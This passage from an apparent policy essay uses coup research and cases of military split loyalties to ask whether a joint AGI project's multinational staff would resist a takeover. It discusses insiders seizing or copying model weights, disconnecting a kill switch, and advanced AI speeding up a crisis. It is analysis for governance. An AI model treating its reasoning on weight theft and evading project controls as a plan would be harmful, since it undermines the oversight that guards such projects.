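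Singh probably gives too little weight to loyalty. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, points to Japan in February 1936, when some undecided officers seemed ready to join a coup until the emperor ordered its suppression. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators' claims of universal support lost credibility once officers learned that Hitler was alive. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a case from Singh's own book, in which the plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the message but loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

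These objections strengthen the case that staff would follow their governments. A staff member knows who leads his country, and may hardly know the project's director. Staff would have a less clear cue if their government was silent or divided. American staff, for example, might not know whether other Americans would obey the president's order if a court declared it illegal. The Canadian colonel in Kabul followed Ottawa rather than his compatriot Hillier, so an instruction from a recognised authority probably matters more than shared nationality.

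A plotter would also find it hard to control what staff heard. In Turkey in 2016, rebel soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but President Recep Tayyip Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone. Foreign governments could similarly contradict a plotter's claims. But staff inside a data centre with no outside connections might hear only from whoever was in charge there.

The theory has to be extended to cover engineers, because Singh's definition of a coup attempt, which Anderson (2016) quotes in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, requires some part of the military, police or security forces to take part. Much of the pressure to pick the winning side in a coup comes from the danger of a gunfight. An engineer can usually stay at home until the dispute is over, so he has less need to guess the winner, though his waiting still helps the group that controls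 the building.

Research on counterbalancing, in which a ruler divides armed power among rival forces, bears more directly on the idea of giving posts to different countries. *Preventing Coups d’état* (2018) finds that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making coordination harder. It does not reduce the number of attempts, and an attempt is more likely in the year after a new force is created. In *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a Hamilton College interview, the political scientist Erica De Bruin said counterbalancing also raises the risk that a coup attempt becomes a civil war.

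If the military evidence carries over, foreign guards and engineers protect a joint AGI project only if they would stay and resist a takeover even when their governments recall them. Separate national guard teams might do so, but they would make an armed standoff at the site more likely.

### Soldiers and project staff

A government has less control over engineers on employment contracts than over soldiers under military law, because an engineer can resign, while a soldier who refuses a lawful order may go to prison. This freedom to resign, together with teams of mixed nationality, makes a joint AGI project less likely than an army to split cleanly along national lines. Because engineers can resign, the host state would also find it harder to rely on its own citizens to help seize the project.

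The best reply is that governments can control their nationals without military law, for example by cancelling security clearances. Unlike the airmen Germany withdrew from the mixed AWACS crews, Nexperia's employees were civilians with ordinary jobs. Its Chinese unit said they could reject outside instructions that its own legal representative had not approved, and promised to keep paying them, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nexperia says Chinese unit operating as usual amid tensions with the Netherlands*. This is evidence of what the unit's managers demanded, but it doesn't show much about how willingly employees complied. The employees also worked at separate national sites, so the case is more relevant to a project's foreign data centres than to mixed teams.

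Contracts would also weaken foreign governments' control over their citizens on the staff more than the host state's control over its own, because the host's citizens still live under its authority. Fewer foreigners might leave, which helps prevent a takeover, but their governments would find it harder to make them stop work or use a switch.

A larger difference is that model weights can be copied. A contingent that leaves a multinational force takes its soldiers and vehicles with it, but a group that copies the weights doesn't deprive anyone else of them. Copying therefore makes a stoppage less likely and rival projects more likely. It also gives staff more reason than soldiers had to seize the common asset, so the lack of seizures in the military record is weaker evidence that an AGI project would avoid them.

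However, a group that stole the weights could not copy the data centres. With few chips, it could run the model on a small scale but would fall behind a rival that could run many more copies and train a successor. Encryption might also make the stolen copy useless. These are good reasons to doubt that every founder could start its own project after a split. They offer much less protection against the United States, which has plenty of computing power outside the project.

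Most of the military disputes lasted long enough for governments to talk. At Pristina, generals had time to consult their capitals before anyone attacked the airfield. Insiders at an AGI project might copy the weights or disconnect a switch within hours, and advanced AI could speed up what followed. Forethought suggests that such an AI might do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. A faster crisis leaves foreign staff less time to call home, so fewer of them would act on fresh instructions. It also favours the people already in the building, most of whom may come from the host state.

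Taking the weights would not complete a takeover, however. Other governments would have weeks or months to respond unless the AI was already powerful enough to stop them. Governments can also decide in advance what their people should do, as they did when they wrote caveats for Afghanistan. A founder could tell its citizens to use the switch as soon as armed men entered the control room.

Such preparations are easier in a national project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a geopolitics division that would write response plans for emergencies such as the theft of model weights and internal power grabs. In a joint project, the members would have to agree on how to respond if one of them attempted a takeover, and the member most likely to attempt it would also read the plans. Each government might therefore keep its most important instructions secret. The project's director would then learn of them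 only when the crisis came, like a force commander facing an unwritten caveat.
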